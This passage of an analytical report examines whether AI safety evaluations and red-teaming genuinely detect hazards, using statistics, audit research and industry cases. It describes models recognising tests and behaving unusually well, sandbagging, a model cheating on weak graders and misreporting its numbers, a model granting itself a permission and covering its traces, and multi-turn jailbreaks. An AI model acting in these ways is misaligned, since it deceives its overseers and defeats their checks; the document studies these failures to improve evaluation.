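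The delay also doesn't help to separate detection from weak detection. A sincere developer with a poor test would presumably respond to a clear warning much as one with a good test would. If the probability of a delay is 0.30 in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observer learns nothing about the quality of the test.

The calculation for ten clean reports also assumed that they were independent, which real reports are not. The same staff write them, often using the same tests, about models that resemble their predecessors. A test that cannot detect some danger will miss it every time. If the first report completely determined what the other nine contained, all ten would provide only as much evidence as one, and the odds would stay at 0.95 to 1. Overstating the evidence in this way matters more when people use clean reports as evidence of safety, because ten passes on a test that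 cannot detect a danger can look like a long record of success.

The electrical safety assessment for Boeing's battery put the chance of a cell venting with smoke at less than one in ten billion flight hours, but two batteries failed within the first 52,000 flight hours. Every review of the figures relied on the same nail test, so anyone who counted the reviews as separate evidence would have been far too confident.

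Counting system cards could also understate how often tests find hazards, because developers normally publish the cards for models they release. A model held back because of testing may leave no public report.

### Reconstructing a single decision

Most developers have released too few models to draw many conclusions from statistics, but one well-documented decision can reveal a lot. Political scientists study single cases like this with a method called process tracing. They use dated records and interviews to reconstruct how something happened, and ask at each step which explanations could have produced the evidence.

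The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named the main kinds of evidence in the 1990s. One is the hoop test, which an explanation must pass to remain viable, though passing gives it little support. For hazard detection, one hoop test is whether decision-makers had the evaluation results before they decided. If they did not, the evaluations played no part in that decision. The evaluations may have made no difference even if decision-makers had the results.

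Smoking-gun evidence strongly supports an explanation when it is found, but its absence barely weakens that explanation. For reassurance, it might be a message written just after a model failed, in which a manager asks for a test the model will pass. Few people put such requests in writing, so finding none is only weak evidence against reassurance. For detection, it might be a record showing that an executive cancelled a launch because of a result that nobody outside the company would ever have heard about.

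Both kinds of evidence have extreme likelihood ratios. In another example with invented numbers, decision-makers would have the results in time with probability 0.98 under detection and 0.60 under reassurance. Passing this hoop test multiplies the odds of detection by only 1.6, but failing it divides them by 20. A secret cancellation might have probability 0.10 under detection and 0.005 under reassurance. Finding one multiplies the odds of detection by 20, and finding none reduces them by about a tenth.

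The order of events during Columbia's last flight illustrates the method. The investigation board found that, before any analysis had begun, shuttle managers officially shared their belief that the foam strike was harmless. It also found that they worried about how the strike would affect the safety argument for later flights. The analysis came before the landing, so it meets the minimum requirement for hazard detection. But the board's findings are fairly strong evidence that the managers wanted the analysis to support a conclusion they had already reached. The evidence is not conclusive, because people with an early opinion can change their minds.

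An investigator also depends on what got into the records. In the Australian scheme, an installers' representative recalled raising safety at a consultation meeting, where the chairman told him, in effect, that they would note the point and move on. He had also gathered that he was not supposed to "rock the boat". The minutes do not match his recollection of the meeting, and anyone relying on them alone would have concluded that safety barely came up. AI companies hold most of the records of their own release decisions, so outsiders face the same problem on a larger scale.

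### Ruling out the other explanations

Rae and Alexander used a method called alternate templates, taken from the social scientist Robert Yin, to decide consistently which safety activities in the four accidents they studied were probatively blind. An activity is probatively blind if it gives more confidence than knowledge. In Yin's method, the researcher writes down the pattern of evidence that each explanation would leave, compares every case with every pattern, and keeps only the cases that match exactly one.

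They listed all the safety activities in the accident reports and collected every mention of each one. They then checked whether each activity met their three requirements for probative blindness and had a link to the accident.

| Explanation | Somebody performed a specific activity | People meant it to provide information about safety | Beliefs stayed the same | The reports linked it to the accident |
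|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probative blindness | True | True | True | True |
| Nobody performed the activity | False | True | True | True |
| Not meant to inform | True | False | True | True |
| Neither blind nor safe | True | True | False | True |
| Irrelevant to this accident | True | True | True | False |

Each rival category differs from probative blindness on exactly one criterion, so one criterion marked "false" is enough to classify an activity. "Neither blind nor safe" covers cases where people understood the danger but failed to deal with it. The researchers identified these cases by what people said or did afterwards. They identified activities that nobody performed partly by words like "should" and "would" in the investigators' reports.

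The criterion about intentions can excuse a check that misses hazards. When Bateman asked readers of a safety magazine's forum whether audits detect early warnings of disaster, one replied that an audit belongs to assurance and that identifying hazards is a separate job. On that view, an audit that misses a hazard isn't blind, because nobody intended it to find hazards. An AI developer could defend a weak test in the same way, but it would have to stop citing the test as evidence that the model is safe. Rae and Alexander limit this defence by still counting a check as intended to inform if people expected it to find nothing only because they thought there was nothing to find.

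A bigger limitation for studying AI evaluations is that the method assumes good faith. Rae and Alexander infer people's beliefs from their actions, which works only if they assume that everybody acted reasonably given what they believed. A manager who ignores a known danger may act exactly like one who sincerely misjudges it. The method can show that a check was uninformative, but it cannot show that the people running it were sincere, because it rules out deliberate negligence from the start.

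An AI release also usually has no accident to record in the last column. Researchers could instead use a hazard confirmed later, such as a dangerous ability that outsiders found after release, and work backwards to the tests that should have caught it. They could also plant a hazard themselves.

### Planting known hazards

In a planted-hazard study, an organiser outside the testing team prepares a set of models, some with a known fault, such as a hidden tendency to sabotage certain tasks, and some without. The testers don't know which models have the fault. They run their usual process in the usual time and report what they find, and the organiser checks their reports against the list of faulty models. Unlike in ordinary testing, the number of hazards is known.

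Say the testers find 18 of 20 planted hazards. The detection rate is 90 per cent, but 20 is a small sample. The textbook formula for a 95 per cent confidence interval gives a range from about 77 to 103 per cent, which is impossible at the upper end. Statisticians prefer the Wilson interval for small samples and rates near 0 or 100 per cent. With n trials, an observed rate p, and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, its limits are:

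[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 18 out of 20, this gives a range of about 70 to 97 per cent. For 180 out of 200, the range would narrow to about 85 to 93 per cent.

Results on models without a fault matter just as much, because a tester who raises the alarm about every model will find 20 hazards out of 20 but can't distinguish faulty models from safe ones. Suppose the testers also raise false alarms about 10 per cent of the safe models. If they detect 90 per cent of the faulty ones, a safe model is nine times as likely as a faulty one to get a clean report. If the true detection rate is 70 per cent, it is only three times as likely, and at 97 per cent it is thirty times as likely. A measured detection rate of 90 per cent therefore leaves a tenfold uncertainty about how much a clean report is worth.

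In a well-known precedent from US airport security, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security sends people through checkpoints with simulated explosives and weapons to see whether Transportation Security Administration (TSA) officers stop them (The Washington Times, 2015, reporting testimony by John Roth, then inspector general). In June 2015 ABC News disclosed that the TSA had failed to stop undercover agents in 67 of 70 recent attempts, according to *TSA Failures Point to Need for Private Airport Security* (Inserra, 2015). The detection rate was about 4 per cent, with a Wilson interval of roughly 1.5 to 12 per cent, so screeners would miss almost nine in ten even at the top of that range.

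Roth's office completed a report on covert tests that September. The Washington Times reported that the investigators had visited eight airports. Techdirt's *TSA* quotes Roth as saying that the testers had no special knowledge or training and that results were consistent at every airport. The TSA classified the results as secret, so it isn't clear whether ABC's figure came from the same round of tests. Roth (2015) told Congress that the work met government auditing standards.

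The testers for the September report tried the whole checkpoint under real conditions rather than one machine at a time, and Roth attributed the failures to technology, procedures and human error together. A later account by his old office, DHS OIG (2019), describes the report more narrowly, as a test of the body scanners' effectiveness. Testing the whole checkpoint was a strength of the design, because a scanner that works perfectly in a laboratory is no use at an airport if an officer misses the alarm. Similarly, an AI developer's automated test might flag a planted fault that is later left out of the summary for executives.

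The tests showed that TSA screening was very poor at finding weapons. A sincere search done badly and a show for passengers would both miss a lot of fake bombs, so to tell which it was, we have to look at what the agency did after the tests.

The June disclosure led to the removal of the TSA's acting head. In testimony quoted by the blog emptywheel, his successor, Peter Neffenger, told Congress that retraining officers would not be enough on its own. The blog's author took his testimony to mean that the TSA had put the speed of screening ahead of security. The detection accounts predict that an agency will look for causes beyond individual officers, as Neffenger did. But removing the acting head could equally have been a way to calm the public.

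There had been earlier warnings. Roth (2016) reports in *Frustrated Travelers* that the inspector general's office had carried out eight covert testing audits since 2004, and a speaker at a U.S. House hearing in November 2015 recalled a 2007 leak showing that screeners had missed dangerous materials 75 per cent of the time. The tests may have been quite different, so the later 96 per cent doesn't show that screening had got worse, but the agency evidently had years of bad results before the scandal. In September 2015 Roth hoped that the days of the TSA "sweeping its problems under the rug" were ending, which suggests he thought it had not dealt openly with the earlier results. He also had an interest in the story, since he presented the episode as proof of his own office's value.

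A detection rate therefore doesn't measure how executives respond to the hazards that testers find. Testers may find 18 of 20 planted hazards and still work for executives who would have released all 20 models. To study the response, the organiser would have to let the planted result reach the release meeting before telling anyone that it was a drill. Executives would strongly object, and the objection might be reasonable if the drill put a real launch date at risk. Rae and Alexander also cite an estimate that about 20 per cent of accidents involve a failure to identify a hazard that the safety work should reasonably have found. If that is roughly right, many accidents would have to be prevented in some other way, even with excellent detection.

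Planted hazards are also limited to those somebody has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that an AI system acting on its own may notice ways to cause harm that humans do not. A team could find every planted hazard and still miss one of these. Planted hazards may also be easier to find than those that arose by accident in training. The detection rate for planted hazards is therefore best treated as an optimistic estimate of the rate for other hazards.

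### Counting what follows a bad result

An organisation's response to test results is easier to study in its internal records. Researchers would collect every test result over a period and note its date, the pass criterion at the time, who saw it, and whether the model, its safeguards, the test or only the wording of the system card changed afterwards. Two people should classify each record separately, without knowing how the model turned out, because hindsight can make an odd result look like an obvious warning.

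The coders should count repeated tests, because staff may repeat an unfavourable test until they get a favourable result, which Rae and Alexander call "double dipping". If a dangerous model fails a test nine times out of ten, and staff may run the test up to four times and keep the best result, the model has a 34 per cent chance of passing, assuming the runs are independent. With ten runs, the chance is 65 per cent. Repeating a doubtful test is often sensible, so the coders should compare how often staff repeat failures with how often they repeat passes. Repeating failures much more often would suggest that staff doubt only unfavourable results.

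*Audit masquerade*, a paper by Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, examined 327 corrective actions, the changes that workplace safety auditors asked for, to see what the audits led organisations to fix. Ben Hutchinson discussed the research on the podcast The Safety of Work, and according to the episode notes, the connection to physical safety improvements was weak. He said that audits "possibly" improve safety, "but it depends", and that some were poorly suited to exploring everyday work and its risks.

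Coding the corrective actions from audits provides more direct evidence of what audits do than most existing evidence, because it looks at how organisations responded to findings and doesn't start from a disaster. But corrective actions alone cannot show what the auditors overlooked. If an auditor asks for better paperwork, the auditor may have missed an unguarded edge on the site, or the site may have been in good physical condition with messy files. A study that combined the coding with an independent inspection, or with planted hazards, could distinguish between these two cases.

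Hutchinson leans toward the worse interpretation, partly because of what auditors told him. In an interview with Kell, in *Audits, Culture, and the Reality of Workplace Safety*, he described sites that make themselves look good for the day of the audit, and auditors who accept evidence that technically meets the requirement while knowing that something isn't right. He also cited New Zealand's Pike River coal mine, where an explosion killed 29 men in 2010. On paper, its ventilation plan followed the best international standards, but in his account it could not work in practice. A manager who read the plan might have worried less about gas, and researchers who code only documents could be misled in the same way.

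For *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) went through 44 reports on major accidents and collected the investigators' statements about what audits could have done differently. They found nine kinds of failure in four groups. Some audits misjudged how serious a threat was, some did too little about known problems that were getting worse, and some left people confused about what the audit was for. Others concentrated on paperwork or missed the threat while praising the organisation's performance, which the paper calls "failing silently".

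A silent failure is about the worst result a safety check can have, because it removes a reason to keep looking. The frequency of silent failures is unknown. An accident had already happened in all 44 cases, as in Rae and Alexander's four, and the researchers recorded what investigators believed would have helped. The audit studies are also not fully independent support for the idea of probative blindness, since Andrew Rae is an author of all of them.

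It would be much easier to ask the people who receive the reports whether they find them useful. Gelderen (2017) studied hospital boards that considered internal audits effective. The boards said that the audits helped them identify patient safety problems and that they used the results to change hospital policy. Those changes, if real, are decent evidence that the audits detected hazards. The boards' approval alone is not, because a board might approve just as much of audits that only reassured it.

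In the same study, auditors picked up soft signals through interviews and site visits, such as an unsafe culture or poor communication between staff, but these did not appear in the written reports. At an AI developer, a tester's unease about a model might likewise be recorded only in notes and chat messages. Researchers who coded only the final reports would then wrongly conclude that the testers had noticed nothing.

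### Writing predictions down before release

After an incident, people can make almost any evaluation history look like either hazard detection or reassurance. They can prevent this by recording their predictions with someone independent before a model's release, as medical researchers register a trial's design before they see the data.

Before each test, a developer's staff would register what they expect it to show, what result would count as a failure and what they would do about one. They would also estimate the probability that outsiders will find a particular problem within, for example, six months. Sincere testers with weak tests are likely to be confident and often wrong. If they give 90 per cent confidence to 20 statements and only 12 turn out to be true, they are overconfident. A company that mainly wants to reassure would probably avoid statements precise enough to be wrong, so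 a refusal to register any is weak evidence that reassurance is its main aim.

The statements might contain assumptions like those in Barnett and Thiergart's paper. They describe AI evaluation as a process in which staff list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxies for the dangerous tasks, and try to get the model to do them. If the model can't, staff infer that it is safe to release. That inference holds only if staff have thought of all the relevant routes to harm, a model that fails the proxy task would also fail the real one, and the testing has drawn out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish such assumptions and justify them to outside experts, except where publication would itself be dangerous.

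Forecasts about future models also require the assumption that a milder precursor ability will appear before the dangerous one and leave enough time to react. This assumption is worth registering because a later model can clearly refute it. For example, a developer might state that no model will be able to run a complete attack on a hardened network until it can reliably do a named simpler task. If a model then manages the attack but not the simpler task, the developer's early-warning test measured the wrong ability.

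In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart wrote that forecasts of this kind had no track record, and doubted there would be enough generations of models to build one before models became dangerous. This makes the accuracy of the forecasts hard to judge. It matters less for judging intent, because a single registered promise to delay after a certain result can be checked as soon as that result comes in.

Outside researchers should register their predictions as well. A critic who thinks a developer's tests are meant only to reassure could say in advance how the developer will respond to its next bad result, and give a probability. Otherwise the critic can treat either response as confirmation, by calling a release reckless or a delay a publicity stunt.

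### Comparing practice before and after a legal duty

When a law first requires developers to publish safety information, they face a new audience that can punish them. Because the date is known, researchers can compare what developers did before and after. If testing is mainly for reassurance, effort should shift towards whatever the law makes visible. A developer that already tested thoroughly for hazards might produce more documents but would have little reason to change its tests. If the tests were weak and the law brings in better methods or more capable outsiders, testers should start to find more hazards.

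Comparing developers covered by a law with developers outside it helps isolate the law's effect. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because models and testing methods change every few months with or without the law. In an invented example, developers under a new duty increase their testing from 10 days per model to 14, while developers outside it go from 10 to 13. Only one of the four extra days is plausibly due to the law. If the covered developers' reports also grow from 40 pages to 120 while the others' grow from 40 to 50, the law has mostly increased documentation rather than testing.

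One practitioner who answered Bateman's question about safety audits judged them by whether they had improved his accident statistics, and said they had not. There are no such statistics for the catastrophes that AI developers test for, so a study has to use intermediate measures, such as the number of serious faults that staff find and fix before release.

Comparing companies covered by a new law with companies that aren't, before and after it takes effect, works less well for AI than for most industries. A law such as California's covers the large developers together, so the companies left for comparison are smaller and have less capable models, which makes them a poor comparison group. Companies also know about a law long before it takes effect and start to adapt, so the "before" period may already include part of the change. If reported faults rise after the law takes effect, the cause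 could be better testing, worse models or just fuller reporting.

Ending a legal requirement to run a test might reveal more about why developers run it than introducing one. If a developer kept paying for the test after the government stopped requiring it, and customers and investors couldn't find out whether it did, the testing would be hard to explain as reassurance for outsiders.

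## What evaluations and red-teaming can detect

A developer that calls a model safe is predicting how it will behave in use from how it behaved in tests. The prediction can be wrong even if staff recorded every test result correctly. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model did better on tests somebody built, and that good tests are hard to build.

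### From a test to a safety claim

Suppose a developer wants to show that a new model could not break into a hospital's computer network on its own. The developer's staff have to decide which kinds of attack to worry about, design tasks that represent those attacks, get the model to perform at its best, score its attempts, and infer from the scores what it could do to a real hospital's network. They can miss the danger at any of these steps.

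Red-teamers who look only for software flaws won't learn whether the model can talk a receptionist into giving away a password. Barnett and Thiergart think a complete enough list of attacks may be possible for misuse by people, because experts can work out what criminals would try. They think this is harder for well-resourced attackers such as governments. There are no such experts on what a model acting on its own would try.

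Staff can't let a model attack a real hospital, so they build a simulated network as a proxy. If the model fails there, they infer that it would fail in the hospital too. That follows only if every route into the hospital requires the skill the proxy measures, and a model that can't get past the simulated firewall might still log in with a stolen password. An easy proxy supports a safety claim better than a hard one does. A model can fail a hard proxy and still be dangerous, but if it fails at something much simpler than the real attack, it probably can't manage the attack. But capable models pass easy proxies, and staff then need another argument for safety.

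A model's first attempt may also fall well short of its best. Testers try to bring out its full ability, which is called elicitation, by giving it better tools, more attempts or extra training on similar tasks. They have an advantage over people who might misuse the model, because they can take a version that has had no safety training and train it further, while the public gets a monitored version. If testers still can't get dangerous help from the model, most criminals probably can't either, unless they steal it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that to rule out harm by a model acting alone, testers would have to get close to the true limit of its abilities, and it is unclear how they could show that they had.

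A model might underperform on an evaluation on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report considers that a person could instruct a model to sandbag, or that a model could do so unprompted to improve its chances of release or reduce monitoring.

Developers increasingly use another AI model to score the attempts. Kumari describes how such a grader might mark an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even though it also includes harmful information. Graders may also prefer longer answers, or answers from models made by their own developer. Results can change when testers reorder the options in a multiple-choice question, as Ryan notes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. If the test questions were in a model's training data, the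 model may simply recognise them.

An accurate score can still measure the wrong thing. A model that refuses every question about suicide gets a high refusal rate but gives no help to people who need it. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of standard safety tests, found that 79 per cent of them reduce safety to a pass or fail rate, which counts a mildly rude answer the same as a usable weapon recipe. The review also warns that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it does.

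The final inference, from test results to real-world behavior, depends on how closely the test matches real-world use. Anthropic advises testers to use the means of access and the environment that the claim covers. For instance, results from a chat window are weak evidence of how the same model will behave when it can run programs and send emails.

Forecasts about the next model also depend on the milder precursor ability appearing far enough ahead of the dangerous one for a test to take place in between. Barnett and Thiergart know of no method for predicting the size of this gap, or whether there will be one. Both abilities could appear between one round of testing and the next.

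They conclude that developers should probably still run evaluations, because the results are informative, but should not use them to argue that a model is safe unless they can justify the assumptions. For high-risk systems, they want development to stop if the justification is inadequate. By their own account, nobody could yet meet this standard for models that act autonomously. The standard would forbid almost everything, as a developer might object, but that does not make the assumptions more secure.

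A bad result needs much less supporting evidence than a good one. If the model breaks into a simulated hospital, staff know they have a problem even if they haven't thought of every other attack or elicited the model's full ability.

### The arithmetic of no failures

Say a tester gives a model 300 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible, statisticians conventionally set this probability to 5 per cent:

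(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

If a tester runs 300 trials and sees no failures, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. A popular model has so many conversations that even a failure rate below 1 per cent could mean a large number of failures.

| True failure rate | Chance that 300 trials show no failures | Expected failures in a million uses |
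|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | About 1 in 5 million | 50,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 10 |

The 300-trial test is very good at exposing common failures but nearly useless for rare ones. A failure that happens once in 10,000 uses has about a 3 per cent chance of appearing in the test, yet it would occur about 100 times in a million uses. A perfect model would always pass and a model with this flaw would pass 97 per cent of the time, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and a pass barely helps to distinguish them. The tester would need about 30,000 trials to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once.

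Whether 100 failures in a million matter depends on what they are. A developer could accept 100 wrong answers about cooking times, but probably not 100 deleted company databases.

The 1 per cent figure also holds only if the trials are independent and the grader catches every failure. If the 300 trials are 30 scenarios, each in ten wordings that make no difference to the model, only 30 trials are independent, and the upper limit rises to about 9.5 per cent. Transcripts from an automated tester that rewinds a conversation and tries a different reply aren't fully independent either, because many share a beginning. If the grader misses half of all failures, the upper limit after 300 clean trials is about 2 per cent.

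A failure rate is a poor guide to misuse because attackers don't send requests at random. A wording that defeats the safeguards may be extremely rare among ordinary requests, but anyone who finds it can reuse and share it. Red-teaming is better suited to this danger because testers search for failures instead of sampling requests.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes automating part of the search with auditor agents. These are AI systems with a large computing budget that change a task or its surroundings, observe how a model responds, and adapt their next attempt. The agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, and a model that fabricated replacement records without telling the user. Such a search can find failures too rare to appear in a few hundred random trials. But nobody can calculate a failure rate from a search that finds nothing, because the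 agents chose which situations to test.

### Danger that builds up over a conversation

In its November 2026 paper, which includes a romance-scam example, Anthropic warns that a model may handle the first message well but go wrong by the fifth, so a single-prompt test would miss the failure.

Longer conversations are riskier partly because they give a model more chances to fail. A model with a 1 per cent chance of a bad response to each message has about an 18 per cent chance of at least one in a conversation of 20 messages, if the chances are independent. A persistent attacker succeeds more often than that because each request builds on the last answer.

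Anthropic recommends that a second AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says, so the conversation can go differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. Testers should also measure how often it refuses harmless requests, since otherwise a model could pass by refusing everything.

The paper gives advice from experience and doesn't measure how much single-prompt tests miss. Researchers at the Swiss university EPFL measured this with a system called STING. Petersen's *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules* describes how STING divides a harmful goal into a series of innocent-looking requests and adjusts them as the conversation goes on. Across 176 scenarios with several leading models, this consistently succeeded more often than a single prompt, and some models completed harmful tasks about twice as often.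 A developer that relied on the single-prompt figure for those models would have underestimated the danger by about half, even if it ran the test correctly.

Doubling is a large effect, but it applies to a tireless attacker with a plan. Ordinary users would presumably cause fewer failures.

### When the model recognises the test

The calculations so far assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. That assumption becomes doubtful once a model can tell whether it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

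In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run. They counted only cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned a test, so the true rate may have been higher. Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to its system card, quoted by Tangermann in *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble*, the model recognised many tests of its behaviour and "would generally behave unusually well after making this observation".

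Suppose a model misbehaves 5 per cent of the time when it takes a situation to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognised no tests, 300 trials would almost certainly expose it. If it recognised 90 per cent of tests, it would have about a 22 per cent chance of getting through all 300 trials without misbehaving. If it recognised 99 per cent, the chance would be about 86 per cent. In all three cases, it would misbehave about 50,000 times in a million real uses.

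Evaluation awareness undermines reassuring results more than worrying ones. A developer that reports no misbehaviour wants people to conclude that the model will behave well in every situation it meets, but that conclusion is unfounded if the model behaved well only because it recognised the test. A single lie during testing is enough to show that the model sometimes lies. The difference is greater in tests of ability, because a model can deliberately fail a hacking task but can't complete one beyond its ability unless the answer has leaked.

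Even so, a bad result may misrepresent how often a model misbehaves. Anthropic suggested that earlier Claude models might have seen that a scenario was fictional and "played along". OpenAI found that models with high rates of metagaming (roughly, thinking about the test and what it rewards) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI had not expected this, and its experiments suggest that the difference depends partly on what a model believes the test is for. For example, a model that thinks a warning is part of a puzzle might try to get round it. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking models even though their absolute figures were inaccurate.

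Anthropic faced a similar question with Claude Opus 4.6. It wrote that the model might take part in harmful misuse more readily in realistic conditions than the tests suggested. But wondering whether a request is a test may also be how the model spots misuse, in which case it would be just as careful with real users. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary on the system card, remarks that it should not be so difficult to find out which is true. Anthropic had also tried steering, or altering the model's internal activity while it runs. This made the model mention being in a test less often but had little effect on its unspoken awareness, so researchers who read only the transcripts might have thought they had solved the problem.

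By late 2026 evaluation awareness seemed to be increasing, though measurements of it were uncertain. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as finding more signs of it in GPT-6.2 than in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a subsection on the possibility that awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an outside test of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 on a honeypot, a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line hardly affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent.

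Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most of peralice's other honeypots. Its accounts of its work looked so honest that peralice at first suspected the automatic grader of raising false alarms. That reaction was close to the Deepwater Horizon crew's response to their pressure readings, but peralice went back and checked, and found that the grader was right. The model had claimed to use different numbers from the ones in its code. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with flaws in its scoring, and peralice tentatively concludes that it lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. Anyone who had run only the honeypots would have concluded that Anthropic had nearly stopped its model from cheating.

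This work took a couple of days, and the fall from 34 to 7 per cent comes from a single environment. Telling a model that it is in a test is also different from letting it work this out for itself. Still, the fall is much larger than the change in Fable 5.1, and it is direct evidence that the model's behaviour depended on whether it had been told about the test.

Researchers can measure how well a model recognises tests by asking it to sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a public tool for this and identifies two sources of bias in earlier work. The choice of model that generated the real-use transcripts accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variation in the measurements, and could change which models appeared most aware. Instructions that helped one model spot tests could leave another doing little better than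 guessing. A low score may therefore mean only that the researchers worded the question badly, so a developer can't safely cite one as proof that the model couldn't tell its tests from real use.

More realistic tests should help. Anthropic now bases some scenarios on transcripts of real internal work, and OpenAI has models continue real conversations with identifying details removed. When the task involves tools, another model has to simulate their responses, and its mistakes can reveal that the scenario is a test. Realism can also conflict with safety. After incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access. This was a sensible precaution, but it makes the remaining tests less like real use.

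The evidence that models are not hiding dangerous abilities is currently weak. Redwood Research analysed Anthropic's argument that its model Mythos Preview was not capable enough to evade monitoring. Redwood agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusions, but largely because they were plausible to begin with, and called the experimental evidence fairly weak. The model may well have recognised the relevant tests, and the testers may not have brought out its full ability.

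### Red-teaming and the charge of "security theater"

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) collected recent cases of red-teaming in the AI industry and surveyed the research literature to find out what people who used the term were doing. Critics often describe red-teaming as theatre, and many of them took the phrase from this review, which made a narrower claim.

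The red-teaming exercises had little in common. Their purposes differed and were often vague. Some teams attacked a model and others a different part of the system, and they used different people, resources and methods. The exercises also led to different decisions about what to report, whom to tell and what to fix. The public therefore learned very little from a company's statement that it had red-teamed its model.

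Feffer and colleagues argued that gestures towards red-teaming, based on its public definitions, as a cure for every possible risk "verge on security theater". This qualified criticism concerns how people talk about red-teaming. The researchers did not conclude that the practice fails to find hazards, and they allowed that companies may use it effectively "behind closed doors". Their review supports the reassurance account as far as public statements go, but it could not show how many hazards private red-teaming caught. They also wrote a bank of questions for planning future exercises, which suggests that they saw some value in the practice.

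Some of the practices they criticised have improved since 2024. Anthropic now tells testers to decide exactly what they want to measure before they begin and to record their set-up so that others can repeat the work. Outside testers also get more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a team from METR access like an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. A team that can see internal systems has a better chance of noticing that a test was unrealistic or that the testers gave up early.

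Testing for misbehaviour is still less mature than testing for ability. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes running simulated scenarios on three Anthropic models, including an early pre-release version of Opus 4.5. It calls such evaluations "still nascent" because testers have to establish whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance, not just whether it could.

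### Hazards that testers found and developers fixed

The best evidence that safety testing detects hazards is its record of finding them. Each working attack that testers demonstrate proves that they could find at least that kind of problem.

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses websites and operates software for a user. UK AISI had tested the agent's safeguards against biological misuse and reported weaknesses, which OpenAI worked to fix. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two security flaws that in some circumstances would have let an attacker take over the agent's computer session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. It also said that CAISI studied the system before launch but did some of its red-teaming on the released product, so these flaws are better evidence of quick repair than of detection before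 release.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the same two institutes attacked the company's safeguards and found universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests. Some of these disguised harmful text so that the filters missed it. The testers also built a system that automatically improved a mediocre attack until it worked. Anthropic used the findings to change its filters. Government testers have no launch to protect, and they found flaws that the company's own staff had evidently missed, which is hard to explain if the testing was only meant to reassure.

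Developers' own tests also find problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, reports that testing showed a safeguard had got worse and that OpenAI adjusted it. Routine comparison with the previous model is good at catching such regressions, because staff know what to measure and have an earlier result to compare with the new one.

Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a case that Anthropic caught while testing early versions of Mythos Preview. The model inserted code into a file to give itself a permission it shouldn't have had, then removed the traces and described this as innocent tidying. The transcript looked harmless, and a reviewer who read only that might well have passed it. But researchers also examined the model's internal activity and found patterns associated with concealment. A tool that translates such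 activity into words rendered the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

The final version seems to have behaved better, which fits the hazard-detection account, though more training might have improved the model even if nobody had noticed the cover-up. Anthropic also said that such cases were extremely rare, and the arithmetic of rare failures applies to the improved version as it does to any other model.

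Companies choose which discoveries to publicise, and a flaw that is already fixed makes good publicity, so the published cases may not be typical. But the flaws were real, which rules out the strongest version of the reassurance account, in which testing finds nothing. The published cases don't show how much testing misses. Planting faults and counting how many the testers find would measure that directly. An easier way to estimate it is to have two teams search the same system separately and compare their lists. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 4 are on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's 12, which suggests that its 10 flaws are about a third of the total. That makes about 30 flaws, of which the teams found 18 and missed 12. The true total is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones.

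Fixing known flaws doesn't protect against new kinds of failure. Anthropic audited a later model, Mythos 5, before release, but has since acknowledged that the audit gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the model later showed in a real incident. The company's pre-release tests now include a hacking exercise with a faulty set-up that can't be solved within the rules, to see whether a model will stop.

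## Whether danger thresholds hold when a model reaches them

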